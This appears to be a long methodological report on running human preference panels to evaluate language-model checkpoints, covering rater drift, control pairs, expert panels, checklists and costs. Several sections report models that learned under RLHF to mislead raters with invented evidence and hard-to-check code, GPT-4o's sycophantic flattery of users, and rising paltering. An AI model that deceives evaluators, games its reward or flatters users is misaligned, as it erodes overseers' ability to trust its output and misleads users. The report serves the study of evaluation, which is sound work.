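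Educational researchers have studied the problem for much longer, because a pupil's mark should not depend on the day someone read the essay. Congdon and McQueen (2000), in *The Stability of Rater Severity in Large-Scale Assessment Programs*, followed 16 trained markers who scored the writing of 8,285 schoolchildren over seven days. Ten of the 16 were significantly harsher or more lenient on the last day than on the first.

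Developers can also cause a shift by changing the instructions. In the study of news summaries described earlier, changing the question turned StableLM's clear loss to GPT-4 into a clear win. Rewording the instructions between two waves will usually have a smaller effect, but that effect could easily exceed a two-point gain.

### Through new raters

A panel's standards can change when its members are replaced, even if each rater's own standards stay the same. In the study of "rather than", a fifth annotator marked 35 of 50 uses as annoying, while the two main annotators had marked four and one of the same 50. The fifth annotator also found uses from 2019 about as annoying as those from 2026, so replacing one of the main annotators with this person would have changed the study's conclusion as well as its percentages.

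That is an extreme case based on few items, and larger groups of raters are more interchangeable. In *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), 47 business experts scored six models' answers to questions about executive decisions. Most experts gave average scores between 3.5 and 4.0 out of 5. That range is as wide as the gap between Fable 5 (4.14) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (3.64), though part of it probably reflects the questions each expert graded. The ten harshest experts and the ten most lenient still ranked the models in much the same order, although the harsh group barely separated the top two. Arnal and colleagues warn that new evaluators would produce different scores, and that an organisation gradually loses access to its original evaluators.

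Turnover among raters is rarely random. When OpenAI trained models to summarise Reddit posts in 2020, it dismissed the weakest raters, judging them partly by how often they agreed with its researchers. This probably reduced mistakes, but on matters of taste it would also have moved the group towards the researchers' preferences.

### Raters who use AI tools

Some raters have a chatbot do their ratings. The panel then includes verdicts from a model judge, even though it is supposed to be independent of such judges.

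Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowd workers. Of those 100, 44 had seen answers they thought a language model had written. One such answer was enough to count a researcher among the 44, so the figure does not show how often crowd workers use language models.

Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) provide much better evidence in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 people who used it at least weekly and did paid studies on Prolific, a recruitment platform, with 712,930 submissions made between December 2022 and February 2026. About 68% had used ChatGPT to help with a study at least once, but it had helped with only 1.0% of the submissions, and this share showed no upward trend.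 The true share could be higher, because most participants also used other chatbots that the researchers could not observe, or lower, because the sample left out people who seldom use ChatGPT.

This kind of drift therefore seems to pose little risk so far to a panel that stays on Prolific. Moving to another platform is riskier. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and Amazon's Mechanical Turk in the summer of 2025. They suspected 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk of using AI, mostly based on records of copying and pasting.

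Suppose people prefer the checkpoint in 55% of pairs and chatbots prefer it in 80%. If chatbots supply a share *h* of the verdicts, the panel reports

55% + *h* × 25 points.

The win rate rises by a quarter of a point at 1%, two points at 8%, and 21 points at 83.7%. A developer who changed platforms between waves could see a 19-point gain even if the model had not changed.

The error can also go the other way. 67% of the suspected AI users correctly answered an easy multiple-choice question about the survey's text, compared with 91% of the others, even though current chatbots get it right. Xu and Malkin think some of these people used AI for the written answers and clicked through the rest carelessly. On a panel, careless clicking would pull the win rate towards 50% and hide a real gain.

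In the Prolific records, only 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. But even one member of a 20-person panel who passes every pair to a chatbot adds more than a point to the win rate in the example.

None of the usual precautions is very reliable. Prolific's AI detector checks only open-ended answers, but about half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or other fixed formats. Researchers paid for nearly all assisted work, including all 60 submissions where the instructions clearly forbade AI. When Xu and Malkin asked people on Prolific not to use AI, the number of suspected users fell from four in 50 to none, which is encouraging but could be luck. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced suspected use to roughly 30%, but about as many participants then gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policy. Many researchers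 look for unusually fast work, but the suspected AI users were, if anything, slower than the others.

Sehgal and colleagues recommend tracking each worker across studies, which makes sense if a few people are responsible for most of the problem. A panel can also include a short written question to see whether the mix of answers changes between waves. When the survey asked for the shape of a red ball, 80% of the suspected AI users answered "sphere" or "spherical", while 69% of the others said "round" or "circle". One such answer doesn't prove that a person used AI, but a sudden increase in "sphere" answers could mean that more people in that wave did.

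### Which comparisons drift distorts

Suppose raters score single answers, and write *q* for an answer's quality and *b* for how generous raters are in a given wave. If a new checkpoint is scored in wave 2 and an old one in wave 1, the difference between their scores is

(q₂ + b₂) − (q₁ + b₁) = (q₂ − q₁) + (b₂ − b₁).

When raters score two checkpoints in different waves, any change in their generosity, *b*, is added in full to the measured difference between the checkpoints. If they score both in the same wave, *b* is the same for both and cancels. It also cancels when raters choose between two answers, because a harsher rater is harsher on both.

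A change in raters' taste alters a checkpoint's win rate against the baseline if it concerns a feature that training changed. For example, a checkpoint might have better content than the baseline and also use many more headings. The better content alone adds 0.20 to the log-odds of winning, which gives a win rate of 55%. In the first wave, raters like the headings, which adds another 0.12 and raises the win rate to 58%. By the second wave, they are tired of them, so the headings subtract 0.12 instead and the win rate falls to 52%, although neither model has changed.

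The phrase "rather than" may be a real example of such drift. Zamaraeva and colleagues found that the raters behind public preference data tended to favour answers containing it, while their own annotators found about one in ten of its uses in 2026 papers annoying. They suspect that a verbal habit starts to bother people only when they meet it repeatedly, which can't be detected by comparing two single answers. If so, raters who return for several waves may come to dislike a habit that newcomers still reward.

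| Design | Raters become harsher | Raters' taste for a changed feature shifts | Raters choose more carelessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores from different waves | Distorts the difference in full | Distorts it | Makes it noisier |
| Win rates against one baseline, from different waves | Cancels | Distorts the difference | Shrinks one margin more than the other |
| Two checkpoints compared directly in one wave | Cancels | Result reflects current taste | Shrinks the margin |

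A shift in raters' taste is not necessarily an error. If users have also grown tired of headings, the later verdict is the better guide to which model to release. But developers who want to know whether training is still improving the model need a constant standard, which they can get only by comparing the checkpoints in the same wave of ratings.

### Control pairs and their limits

Developers can detect drift by showing raters the same pairs of old answers, called *control pairs*, in every wave. Because the answers stay the same, any change in the verdicts beyond chance must come from the raters or the conditions they work in. Testing programmes similarly mix pupils' answers from earlier years into the new marking.

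OpenAI used a version of this check in its summarisation project. Most batches of work included comparisons between summaries from an early model and summaries written by people, and the share of verdicts for each stayed roughly constant, within noise. How reassuring this is depends on the amount of noise, which is large unless there are many control judgements. For *n* independent judgements per wave, with a win rate near 50%, the 95% interval for the change between two waves is about

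±1.96 × √(0.25/n + 0.25/n) = ±1.96 × √(0.5/n).

With 100 control judgements per wave, the margin of error on the change between two waves is ±14 points. If the preference on the control pairs falls from 60% to 50%, the true change could be anything from a fall of 24 points to a rise of 4.

Having the same raters judge the same pairs again narrows the interval, because only reversed verdicts add noise. If raters reverse a share *f* of their verdicts and the net change is small, the interval is ±1.96 × √(f/n). Setting *f* to 0.5 gives the first formula again, because independent verdicts that split evenly differ half the time.

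| Control judgements per wave | Independent | Same raters and pairs, 32% reversed | Same raters and pairs, 16% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±14 points | ±11 points | ±8 points |
| 500 | ±6 points | ±5 points | ±3.5 points |
| 2,000 | ±3 points | ±2.5 points | ±1.8 points |

When chatbot users judged the same pairs again after three days, 32% changed their judgments. That figure includes people who changed from a preference to "about the same", so a panel that leaves out ties may see fewer reversals.

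These intervals are still wide compared with late-stage gains. Detecting a two-point drift with 90% power would take about 13,100 independent control judgements per wave, or about 8,400 if the same raters repeat the same pairs and reverse 32% of their verdicts. An affordable number of control pairs can reveal a botched instruction or a bad batch of new raters, but it cannot show that a two-point gain between waves is real.

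Developers should not simply subtract the change in ratings of the control pairs from their main result. A panel of 6,568 judgements measures a win rate to within about 1.2 points, and a correction based on 100 control judgements would add an error of up to 14 points. The control pairs may also differ from the new pairs in length or style, in which case the correction would be wrong even without noise.

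Raters may also remember repeated pairs and give the same verdict again to appear consistent. If this happens with half the pairs, a real drift of six points shows up as three, and the smaller number of reversals makes the misleading result look more precise. Long gaps between waves and mixing the repeats with many new pairs both help. Developers can also give some of the control pairs to returning raters who have not seen them before. If verdicts change on those pairs but not on the repeated ones, memory is a likely reason.

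### A procedure for repeated panels

For a panel that will run in several waves, the following steps cover the main kinds of drift:

1. Keep the instructions, platform, pay and length of session the same, and record any change that is unavoidable.
2. Include the same control pairs in every wave, in random positions. Some should differ mainly in features that training tends to change, such as length or formatting, because a shift in taste may not show on other pairs.
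3. Repeat a few pairs late in each session and others in the next wave, with left and right swapped. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), in which people rated how similar two answers were, used delayed repeats of this kind and also included pairs of identical answers. Raters gave the identical pairs the highest similarity score in 46 of 48 judgements. In a preference panel, the right verdict on such a pair is a tie.
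4. Have raters judge an old checkpoint again beside each new one. If the sixth checkpoint won 54% against the baseline in March and the eighth wins 56% in June, the panel should also compare the sixth with the eighth in June, and developers should base their conclusion on that comparison.
5. Keep some of the old raters when new ones join, and give both groups the same control pairs.

The last step helps to distinguish changes in raters' standards from the effects of replacing raters. Suppose the newer answer in the control pairs won 60% of the time in March and 55% in June, when half the panel was new. If the returning raters still prefer it 60% of the time and the newcomers only 50%, the drop comes from the newcomers. If both groups are at 55%, the returning raters have changed. With a few hundred judgements per group, only large differences will stand out from chance. The newcomers also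 have less practice, so a gap between the groups may shrink after a wave or two. Developers should wait for that before deciding they recruited the wrong people.

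## Hard tasks: what raters can and cannot judge

Even a blinded panel with plenty of raters and stable standards can prefer wrong answers if the raters can't spot the errors. The risk is greatest on long or technical tasks, where developers also have the most to gain from a model that improves itself.

### When approval rises and correctness does not

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how often people accept wrong answers, using two tasks with known solutions. In the reading task, a model received a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens, picked one of two answers and argued for it. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program to solve a difficult problem. Each problem had an average of 34 tests, and the program counted as correct only if it passed all of them.

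For each task, the researchers trained a small open model, with about 7 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning and compared it with the same model before this training. The reading model's reward came from a scoring program, and they tried one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and another trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests for each problem.

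The raters were better prepared than most. The researchers hired 45 people for the reading task, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and kept 35 after a trial round. For the programming task, they kept 10 of 20 students. They dropped people who judged badly, agreed blindly with the model or seemed to be using ChatGPT. Raters did not know which version had written an answer, never judged the same question twice, and earned more for correct judgments. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, and could run their own tests on the programs. The evaluation covered 250 questions per task.

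| Setting | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted, before and after training | Mistaken verdicts, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward learned from verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Reading, reward learned from Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

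Approval rose in every setting, although the share of correct answers hardly changed. The false positive rates come only from questions that both versions got wrong, so they can't be explained by the trained model moving its mistakes to questions where they are harder to spot. In the first setting, raters ended up wrong more than half the time, which is worse than chance.

Carelessness does not explain the change. Raters used the full three minutes on the reading questions with both versions, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds versus 540). The change was also not caused by a few gullible raters, since between 71% and 90% of them, depending on the setting, made more mistakes on the trained model's answers.

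The trained models' mistakes were harder for raters to detect. Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the earlier version's evidence was sometimes nonsensical, and its arguments sometimes switched from one answer to the other. The trained version's arguments supported the same answer throughout and included statistics that looked relevant. The trained programming model's incorrect programs were more tangled, so raters gave up reading them and relied on tests. One such program passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier version's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but its clear layout made the error easy to find.

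The raters' verdicts never entered the training, so this panel was held out in the usual sense. But before designing the programming reward, Wen and colleagues observed that their raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, and they chose a reward that imitated this. A developer does something similar by giving a model judge the same guidelines as the human panel. The model being trained never sees the panel's verdicts, but it can still learn to satisfy the method the raters use.

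### Why more raters would not help

Chance errors shrink as a panel grows, but a mistake that most raters share does not. Suppose each version receives *n* independent verdicts, and *b* is the part of the measured rise in approval that comes from fooled raters. The expected squared error of the result is then about

b² + 0.5/n.

If the whole nine-point rise in the second reading setting is a mistake, b² is 0.0081, which is larger than the sampling variance once *n* exceeds 62. With 250 verdicts per version, the 95% interval around the nine points is about ±9 points. With 25,000 it is ±0.9 points, so the developers can be almost certain that the model improved when it did not.

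Majority votes can increase mistakes, because they help only when each rater is right more often than wrong. In the first setting, individual raters accepted 41% of wrong answers before training and 65% after, a rise of 24 points. If all wrong answers were equally persuasive, a majority of three raters would have accepted 37% before training and 72% after, a rise of 35 points.

Raters' mistakes can reverse a result if, unlike random mistakes, they depend on which model wrote the answer. Suppose a checkpoint is right on 50% of questions and its baseline on 55%, and raters accept 80% of the right answers from either. If they also accept 70% of the checkpoint's wrong answers and 45% of the baseline's, they approve 75% of the checkpoint's answers and 64% of the baseline's, so the checkpoint looks 11 points better when it is actually 5 points worse.

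### A disputed training setup

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) attributes much of the original paper's result to faults in the training code. In the reading task, the code cut each passage to a few hundred tokens before giving it to the model. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The scoring programs were given no passage, so they could reward an argument for being convincing but not for being correct.

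When Chandna and colleagues gave the whole passage to both the model and the scoring program, the model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training instead of falling. They had to switch to a newer model that could handle the longer text, and they also had it reason before answering. With the newer model and the shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose.

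They tested only one of the two reading rewards and did not repeat the human evaluation. In the programming task, a milder version of the fault cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. They report that the original researchers defended the limited information as a realistic part of the design.

The criticism seems right about ordinary training. A company would regard hiding the passage from its own scoring program as a bug, and the 24-point rise is a poor estimate of what a competent training run would produce. But the criticism matters less for whether a panel can be fooled, because the raters could see the passage and still accepted more of the model's wrong answers after it was trained.

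Self-rewarding training can also recreate the fault without any bug. A model judge that lacks the knowledge to check an answer can only judge how plausible it seems, and Zhou's judge appeared to do this even on school mathematics. Both reading experiments found that accuracy improved when the reward depended on correctness. Training improved accuracy when the scoring program could check the answer. When Wen and colleagues also tried rewarding true correctness, accuracy rose and raters' acceptance of wrong answers increased far less.

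The experiment has other limits. Its models are small and old. Current models would get most of these questions right, so raters would have fewer wrong answers to accept, but the remaining mistakes would probably be harder to find. Raters also had only three minutes, too little to read a 5,000-token passage, which takes about 15 minutes at an ordinary speed. They were more like crowdworkers skimming an answer than specialists with an afternoon to check it.

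### Satisfied users and uneasy testers

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar split between satisfaction and honesty. After reinforcement learning from human feedback, the share of a model's answers with the top satisfaction rating rose by 48%, to more than 80%. In one set of tests, all four kinds of misleading language the researchers counted became more common, including unverified claims and paltering (using true statements to create a false impression). This is weaker evidence about panels that judge whether answers are correct, because satisfaction ratings don't measure correctness. It applies more directly to panels whose raters only choose the answer they like better.

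OpenAI encountered this problem in a released product, an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. It began rolling out the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more eager to please. The model flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

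Before the release, some testers noticed that the model seemed slightly off, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an account from the education company DeepLearning.AI. But the update had done well in A/B tests, in which some users get the new version and others the old one, so OpenAI released it. The company later attributed the sycophancy to too much training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions.

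The users in the A/B tests far outnumbered the testers, but their approval was poor evidence that the training had gone well, because they were giving the same kind of quick reaction that the training had rewarded. The testers' evidence was vague, partly because OpenAI had asked them to focus on tone and style and had not told them to look for sycophancy. A few uneasy testers should not always outweigh thousands of content users, since testers may well have similar doubts about updates that turn out fine. When testers raise such a doubt, it is better to run a small targeted panel, in this case with prompts in which the user is plainly mistaken or about to do something rash.

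### Expert panels

If raters accept wrong answers because they know too little, developers can hire people who know more. OpenAI did this for *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a set of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and engineering. The professionals needed at least four years' experience and averaged 14. They also had to pass an interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz.

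For the 220 tasks that OpenAI made public, experts from the relevant occupation read the request and any reference files. They ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work, such as a model's report and one by a human professional, and explained their rankings. A comparison took more than an hour on average, and 109 minutes when the grader was new to the task. Each model attempted each task three times, and three experts graded each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model.

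Experts with this much time should miss fewer errors than people with three minutes, but they still agreed with one another only 71% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues count half an agreement when one expert calls a tie and another picks a winner, so the multiplier of 2.4 that goes with 71% raw agreement is only a rough guide here. The 71% average also includes some contests that were easy to judge. GPT-4o beat the human professional in only 12.5% of comparisons, so if ties were rare, two experts picking at random at that rate would agree 78% of the time. As with the research reports, agreement was highest when the contest was most one-sided.

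A second group of experts reviewed tasks on which GPT-5 had lost to a professional. In 23% of their ratings, they judged GPT-5's work to be better. Their most common verdict was that GPT-5's work was acceptable but not as good. About 29% of ratings were bad or catastrophic. The catastrophic ratings, roughly 3% of the total, covered errors such as a wrong diagnosis. A panel on professional work should also rate how serious the faults are, because a win rate counts a wrong diagnosis and a badly formatted table as one loss each.

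A single preference also mixes accuracy with presentation. Claude Opus 4.1 did best overall, matching or beating the professional in 47.6% of comparisons, and was especially strong on layout. GPT-5 stood out for accuracy and lost mainly because of formatting errors. A longer prompt, much of it about checking the layout of files, raised GPT-5's win rate by five points without any training. This was a real improvement, since customers want documents that open properly, but developers who want to know whether a checkpoint reasons better would need to ask raters about accuracy separately.

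Patwardhan and colleagues admit that the style of the work could also reveal its source. OpenAI's own models used many em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

Because experts are slow, OpenAI also built an automated grader from GPT-5, which agreed with the experts 66% of the time. Experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, but this five-point gap understates the difference in error rates. If all disagreement came from independent mistakes and nobody declared ties, the experts would err on about 18% of pairs and the grader on about 26%. The grader also did worse on strong OpenAI models, perhaps because it was biased toward its own model family. Patwardhan and colleagues do not regard it as a full substitute for experts.

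### More time and better tools

More time helps when raters have the evidence in front of them, but not when they lack the knowledge to judge an answer, such as an understanding of tax law. Groups of three to five people with no time limit produced the right answers in the reading task, so people can evidently settle such questions if they read the passage. It is less clear how quickly the false positive rate falls as raters get more time. Developers could find out by giving a random part of the panel unlimited time on questions with known answers. They may then have to accept fewer judgements, which is worthwhile only if haste was causing the mistakes.

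Tools help raters check things that are tedious or impossible to check by eye, but they can miss the same errors as the training reward. The programming raters could run any tests they liked, yet they still accepted 48% of the wrong programs the model wrote after training. Their tests resembled the two easy tests that supplied the reward, so a model trained to pass those was likely to pass the raters' tests too. The raters' verdicts correlated almost as strongly with the reward (0.59) as with each other (0.63), and less strongly with true correctness (0.49).

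The raters needed a tool that checked something else. For programming tasks, it could generate large and unusual inputs and compare the program's outputs with those of a slow but reliable solution. For reading tasks, it could search the passage for each quotation in the model's argument, which would expose invented quotations. But a model can also mislead with genuine quotations, as the trained reading model sometimes did. A rater who has just seen that every quotation is genuine may even trust the argument more than it deserves.

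### Checklists of facts

A panel can check whether an answer contains particular facts instead of judging which answer is better. *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) uses this approach for 200 professional tasks that depend on charts, drawings and scans. Each task has a checklist of about 71 items, each stating a value or feature that the finished work should contain. Three experts independently judged one piece of work for each of 50 tasks, without knowing which model had produced it, and were unanimous on 99.7% of the checklist items.

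This is much higher than 71%, but experts had done much of the difficult judging before the raters began. For each task, one expert had spent three to eight hours collecting the files, solving the task and writing the checklist, and a second expert had reviewed the task. Raters can agree on every item in a checklist that omits an important requirement. The study also concentrated on substantive items with high weights, so agreement on minor formatting rules could be lower.

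Raters using a checklist can still disagree if its items don't have definite answers. In a study of executive decisions, Arnal and colleagues gave each question a checklist of 5 to 10 items and had two experts grade every answer. The experts' agreement, measured by Kendall's tau (1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones), was 0.34 for overall preference and 0.43 for checklist scores. Ignoring ties, two experts put 67% of answer pairs in the same order by preference and about 72% by checklist. Experts can check whether a spreadsheet contains a certain total, but they can reasonably disagree about whether a plan deals adequately with local employment rules.

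The author's influence also makes some comparisons unfair. Arnal and colleagues found that expert-written answers satisfied 94.9% of checklist items, compared with 61.9% for the best model, Fable 5. But the experts had also written the questions and checklists, so they knew what the checklists required. They had revised each question or its checklist, about 30 times on average, until a small model's answers satisfied no more than 60% of the items. This makes a test harder, but it may favour items that models tend to miss over items that matter most. In blind rankings, graders put the expert's answer first 74% of the time, which is better evidence that the experts' answers were stronger.

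Even a good checklist covers only what its author thought of. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) graded answers to 615 business-school questions using checklists drawn from instructors' solutions. They point out that such grading does not check for false or unsupported statements outside the list. A long answer therefore has more chances to include each required point and loses no marks for extra mistakes. This is a serious problem when self-rewarding training has made answers longer.

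Partial credit can also hide an important omission. In the same study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 satisfied 88.4% of the items on average, but it satisfied every item on only 49.6% of the questions. The average is more useful for tasks like a strategy essay, which can be excellent even if it misses one of the instructor's points. The second figure is more useful when a single omission makes the answer useless, as when a drug prescription lacks the right dose.

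A panel could copy a check from Patel and colleagues, who had three trained annotators each write their own grading criteria for some questions and grade the answers before seeing the existing checklist or its scores. If a checkpoint beats its baseline under one annotator's criteria but loses under another's, the result depends mainly on which criteria were chosen. Developers can also ask raters whether the answer contains any serious error, including one the checklist doesn't cover. Raters will probably agree less on that question, because they again have to find the error themselves.

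The public GDPval tasks now have expert-written checklists too. Singh and colleagues had a model judge grade the work of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon against them, and it satisfied 88% of the items by weight. That figure is weak evidence of how often professionals would prefer the model's work, because a report can include nearly everything on a checklist and still be rejected in favor of one that is easier to use.

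The same kind of model judge agreed with the human experts on 96.2% of the items in the 50-task study. It passed 7.1% of the items that most experts had failed, and failed 2.1% of the items most had passed. These error rates are low, but even slight leniency matters if the judge is more lenient toward some models than others, because the two best models in the study were only 2.2 points apart on the harder items.

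### Help from another model

Language models can also help raters by writing tests, criticising an answer or debating another model in front of the rater. This could let people judge work they otherwise couldn't, but it brings model judgement into a check that was supposed to be independent of it.

An assistant can make raters more accurate and still make the comparison between two models less fair. In the second reading setting, raters accepted 47% of wrong answers before training and 70% afterwards. Suppose an assistant catches 60% of the wrong answers that raters would have accepted from the earlier version, but only 20% of those from the trained model, because training has also made the model's answers more convincing to other models. Raters then accept 19% of the earlier version's wrong answers and 56% of the trained model's. Both rates are lower, but the gap has grown from 23 points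 to 37. This could happen in practice, since judges from other families also accepted more wrong answers after training in Zhou's audit.

Testing the assistant on planted errors may not reveal the problem. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. In earlier research, such a detector had separated bad programs from good ones almost perfectly when a model was deliberately trained to write flawed programs on a cue. The detector did little better than guessing on programs from Wen and colleagues' own model, whose flaws had arisen in training. Developers should therefore test an assistant on real mistakes made by the checkpoint and the baseline, and compare how many it finds in each.

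Higher agreement among assisted raters is not good evidence either. In the study of executive decisions, a model judge's preference rankings matched individual experts' rankings (tau 0.47) better than the experts' rankings matched one another (0.34). But the judge's scores exaggerated the differences between models, giving the best model 4.54 out of 5 where people gave 4.14, and the weakest 2.72 where people gave 3.04. Raters who deferred to this judge would agree with one another more often and report a larger gap between models than they would find on their own.

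The safest help an assistant can give raters is evidence they can check themselves. If the assistant finds an input on which a program fails, the rater can run the program on that input and see the failure without having to trust the assistant. The rater can't check a remark that the program "looks robust" in this way. A search for errors can only prove an answer wrong. If the assistant finds none, the answer may be right, or it may be wrong in a way that fooled the assistant.

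Developers can limit the assistant's influence by collecting each rater's verdict before showing any help and again afterwards. If the checkpoint wins 52% of comparisons before and 60% after, they can count how many of the changed verdicts rest on an error that the rater confirmed. Seeing the pair twice may change some verdicts, so a random subset of the panel should judge it again without help. The assisted win rate is useful if future users will have similar assistants, but it is not a purely human check.

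### When the model knows more than the experts

On some professional work, experts' answers are still clearly better than any model's, as in the blind rankings of executive decisions. On the GDPval tasks, a model was already close to matching professionals in 2025. Patwardhan and colleagues see it as an advantage that win rates have no upper limit, because developers can keep replacing the baseline with a stronger one. But a better model can lose when judging the answers requires knowledge the graders lack.

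Suppose experts know the right answer to 90 of 100 questions and share a misconception about the other ten. The baseline always gives the answer the experts expect, so it is right on 90. The checkpoint is right on all 100. If the experts see no difference between the two on the first 90 questions and choose at random, the checkpoint wins about 45 of them. It loses the last ten because its answers contradict what the experts believe. Its overall win rate is therefore about 45%, even though it is more accurate than the baseline.

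A good explanation could change the experts' minds, but they can tell it from a misleading one only if it gives them something to verify. Mathematicians accept surprising results because they can follow the proof, and a doctor may accept an unfamiliar diagnosis once someone points out a detail on the scan. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, however, the reading model's explanations persuaded people to accept wrong answers. For some claims, such as a long-range strategic judgement, there may be very little that experts can verify.

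Developers can test where a panel starts to fail. They can collect questions that a few specialists can settle, then have ordinary experts judge the checkpoint's and the baseline's wrong answers to them. If the experts accept many more of the checkpoint's errors, a win for the checkpoint on questions that nobody can settle deserves little trust. With 90% power, detecting a rise in the acceptance rate as large as the one from 47% to 70% takes about 90 wrong answers from each model, while detecting a five-point rise takes about 2,100. A good result is only mildly reassuring, because people may make kinds of mistakes on the hardest questions that they don't make on the specialists' questions.

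Sometimes developers can wait to see whether a forecast comes true or whether a program runs for months without crashing. These outcomes don't depend on what raters know, but they are slow, and many are noisy. A sound business plan can fail because of a recession, and nobody learns how the baseline's plan would have done in its place.

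## What a panel costs and how often it can be run

Waiting for real outcomes is slow, but so is a human panel, and the panel also costs money. The bill is roughly

cost = judgements × hours per judgement × hourly rate + recruitment and quality control,

where the hourly rate includes the fee of the platform that supplies the raters.

### Pay for crowd workers and experts

According to Prolific's *What is your pricing?*, researchers must pay participants at least $8 an hour, and Prolific recommends at least $12. Prolific also charges a fee on that pay, which is 42.857% for companies and 33.3% for universities and non-profits. At $12 an hour, a company therefore pays $17.14 in total for an hour of a participant's time, or $1.43 for a five-minute judgement.

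Prolific also cites research suggesting that people expect an hourly rate of about $12.50 for short studies and $16 for half-hour ones, and that lower pay attracts a narrower group. Prolific earns a percentage of the pay, so it benefits from recommending higher rates. But the concern about low pay is reasonable, especially for repeated panels, where a pay cut between waves could change who takes part.

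Careful reading costs more. Wen and colleagues paid $3 for each correct verdict on a reading question and $1.50 for each wrong one. At three minutes per question, that works out to $30 to $60 an hour.

Experts are much more expensive, and their price is rising. In January 2026, *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills’* (Angelo, 2026) reported that Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to train and evaluate AI models, paid them an average of $86 an hour. By September the company's stated average was $111, according to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*. Mercor offered doctors $110 to $250 an hour and lawyers $60 to $150. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* describes offers of up to $400 for civil rights attorneys and $170 for condensed matter physicists.

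Most work on AI models pays less than this. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, a live count of job advertisements, gave a median of $50 an hour on 5 December 2026. Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary* puts AI trainers' average pay at $31. Advertised rates probably overstate what people receive, and pay varies greatly by location. Cook's *Scale AI platform offers US doctors up to $180 an hour* relays a report that the same platform offered at most $7.50 for work in Tagalog in the Philippines. A developer could save money by hiring wherever pay is lowest, but the panel would then measure the preferences of people there, who may not resemble the model's users.

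These figures are what workers get, and the developer also pays the company that recruits them. Dagens PS reports that Mercor pays out more than $4 million a day, or about $1.5 billion a year, and that its annualized gross revenue passed $2 billion in June. That implies a markup of about 37%, close to Prolific's fee, and suggests that an average expert hour costs a developer about $150. These estimates are rough because the payout and revenue figures may not cover the same months.

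### Two panels priced

Detecting a 52% win rate with 90% power takes 6,568 decisive judgements. That is about 550 hours of work if each judgement takes five minutes, or more than three working years if each takes an hour.

The other case is GDPval, for which Patwardhan and colleagues collected 1,980 expert comparisons per model, nine for each of 220 tasks. At one hour per comparison, this is about one working year for one person. They do not give the rate they paid, so the table uses Mercor's average. The table also adds Prolific's fee to the crowd workers' pay and the estimated 37% to everyone else's.

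| Panel | Hours | Pay per hour | Total with fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,568 judgements by crowd workers, five minutes each | 547 | $12 | $9,400 |
| 6,568 judgements at the median advertised rate, five minutes each | 547 | $50 | $37,500 |
| 1,980 comparisons by experts, one hour each | 1,980 | $111 | $300,000 |
| 6,568 judgements by experts, one hour each | 6,568 | $111 | $1 million |

The GDPval figure is probably too low, since comparisons took more than an hour on average. If each comparison took 109 minutes, as it did when the task was new to the expert, the cost would be nearly $550,000 per model. Ranking several answers together can save time because the expert reads the task only once. In Arnal and colleagues' study of executive decisions, an expert took about five hours to grade and rank six answers to a question. That works out to about 20 minutes for each of the 15 pairs, although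 the verdicts are not independent.

GDPval's panel is also less precise than 1,980 independent comparisons would be, because it collected nine verdicts on each of 220 tasks. If the nine verdicts on a task were independent, the panel could reliably detect a win rate as low as about 53.6%. If they always agreed, the panel would be no better than 220 single verdicts and could reliably detect only win rates of 61% or more. The actual threshold is somewhere in between. Using 1,980 different tasks would have been more informative, but each task takes a professional seven hours on average, so another verdict on an existing task is much cheaper than a new task with a professional's answer to compare against.

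### Recruitment and quality control

A realistic crowd panel costs about $16,000 at $12 an hour, or $21,000 at $16, well over the $9,400 in the table. Allowing for ties raises the number of judgements from 6,568 to about 8,300. Adding 500 control pairs and a second rater on 300 prompts brings the total to 9,100. If the developers discard a tenth of the work as careless but still pay for it, they need about 10,100 judgements. At 40 pairs per person, that takes about 250 people, and 20 minutes of paid training for each adds 84 hours.

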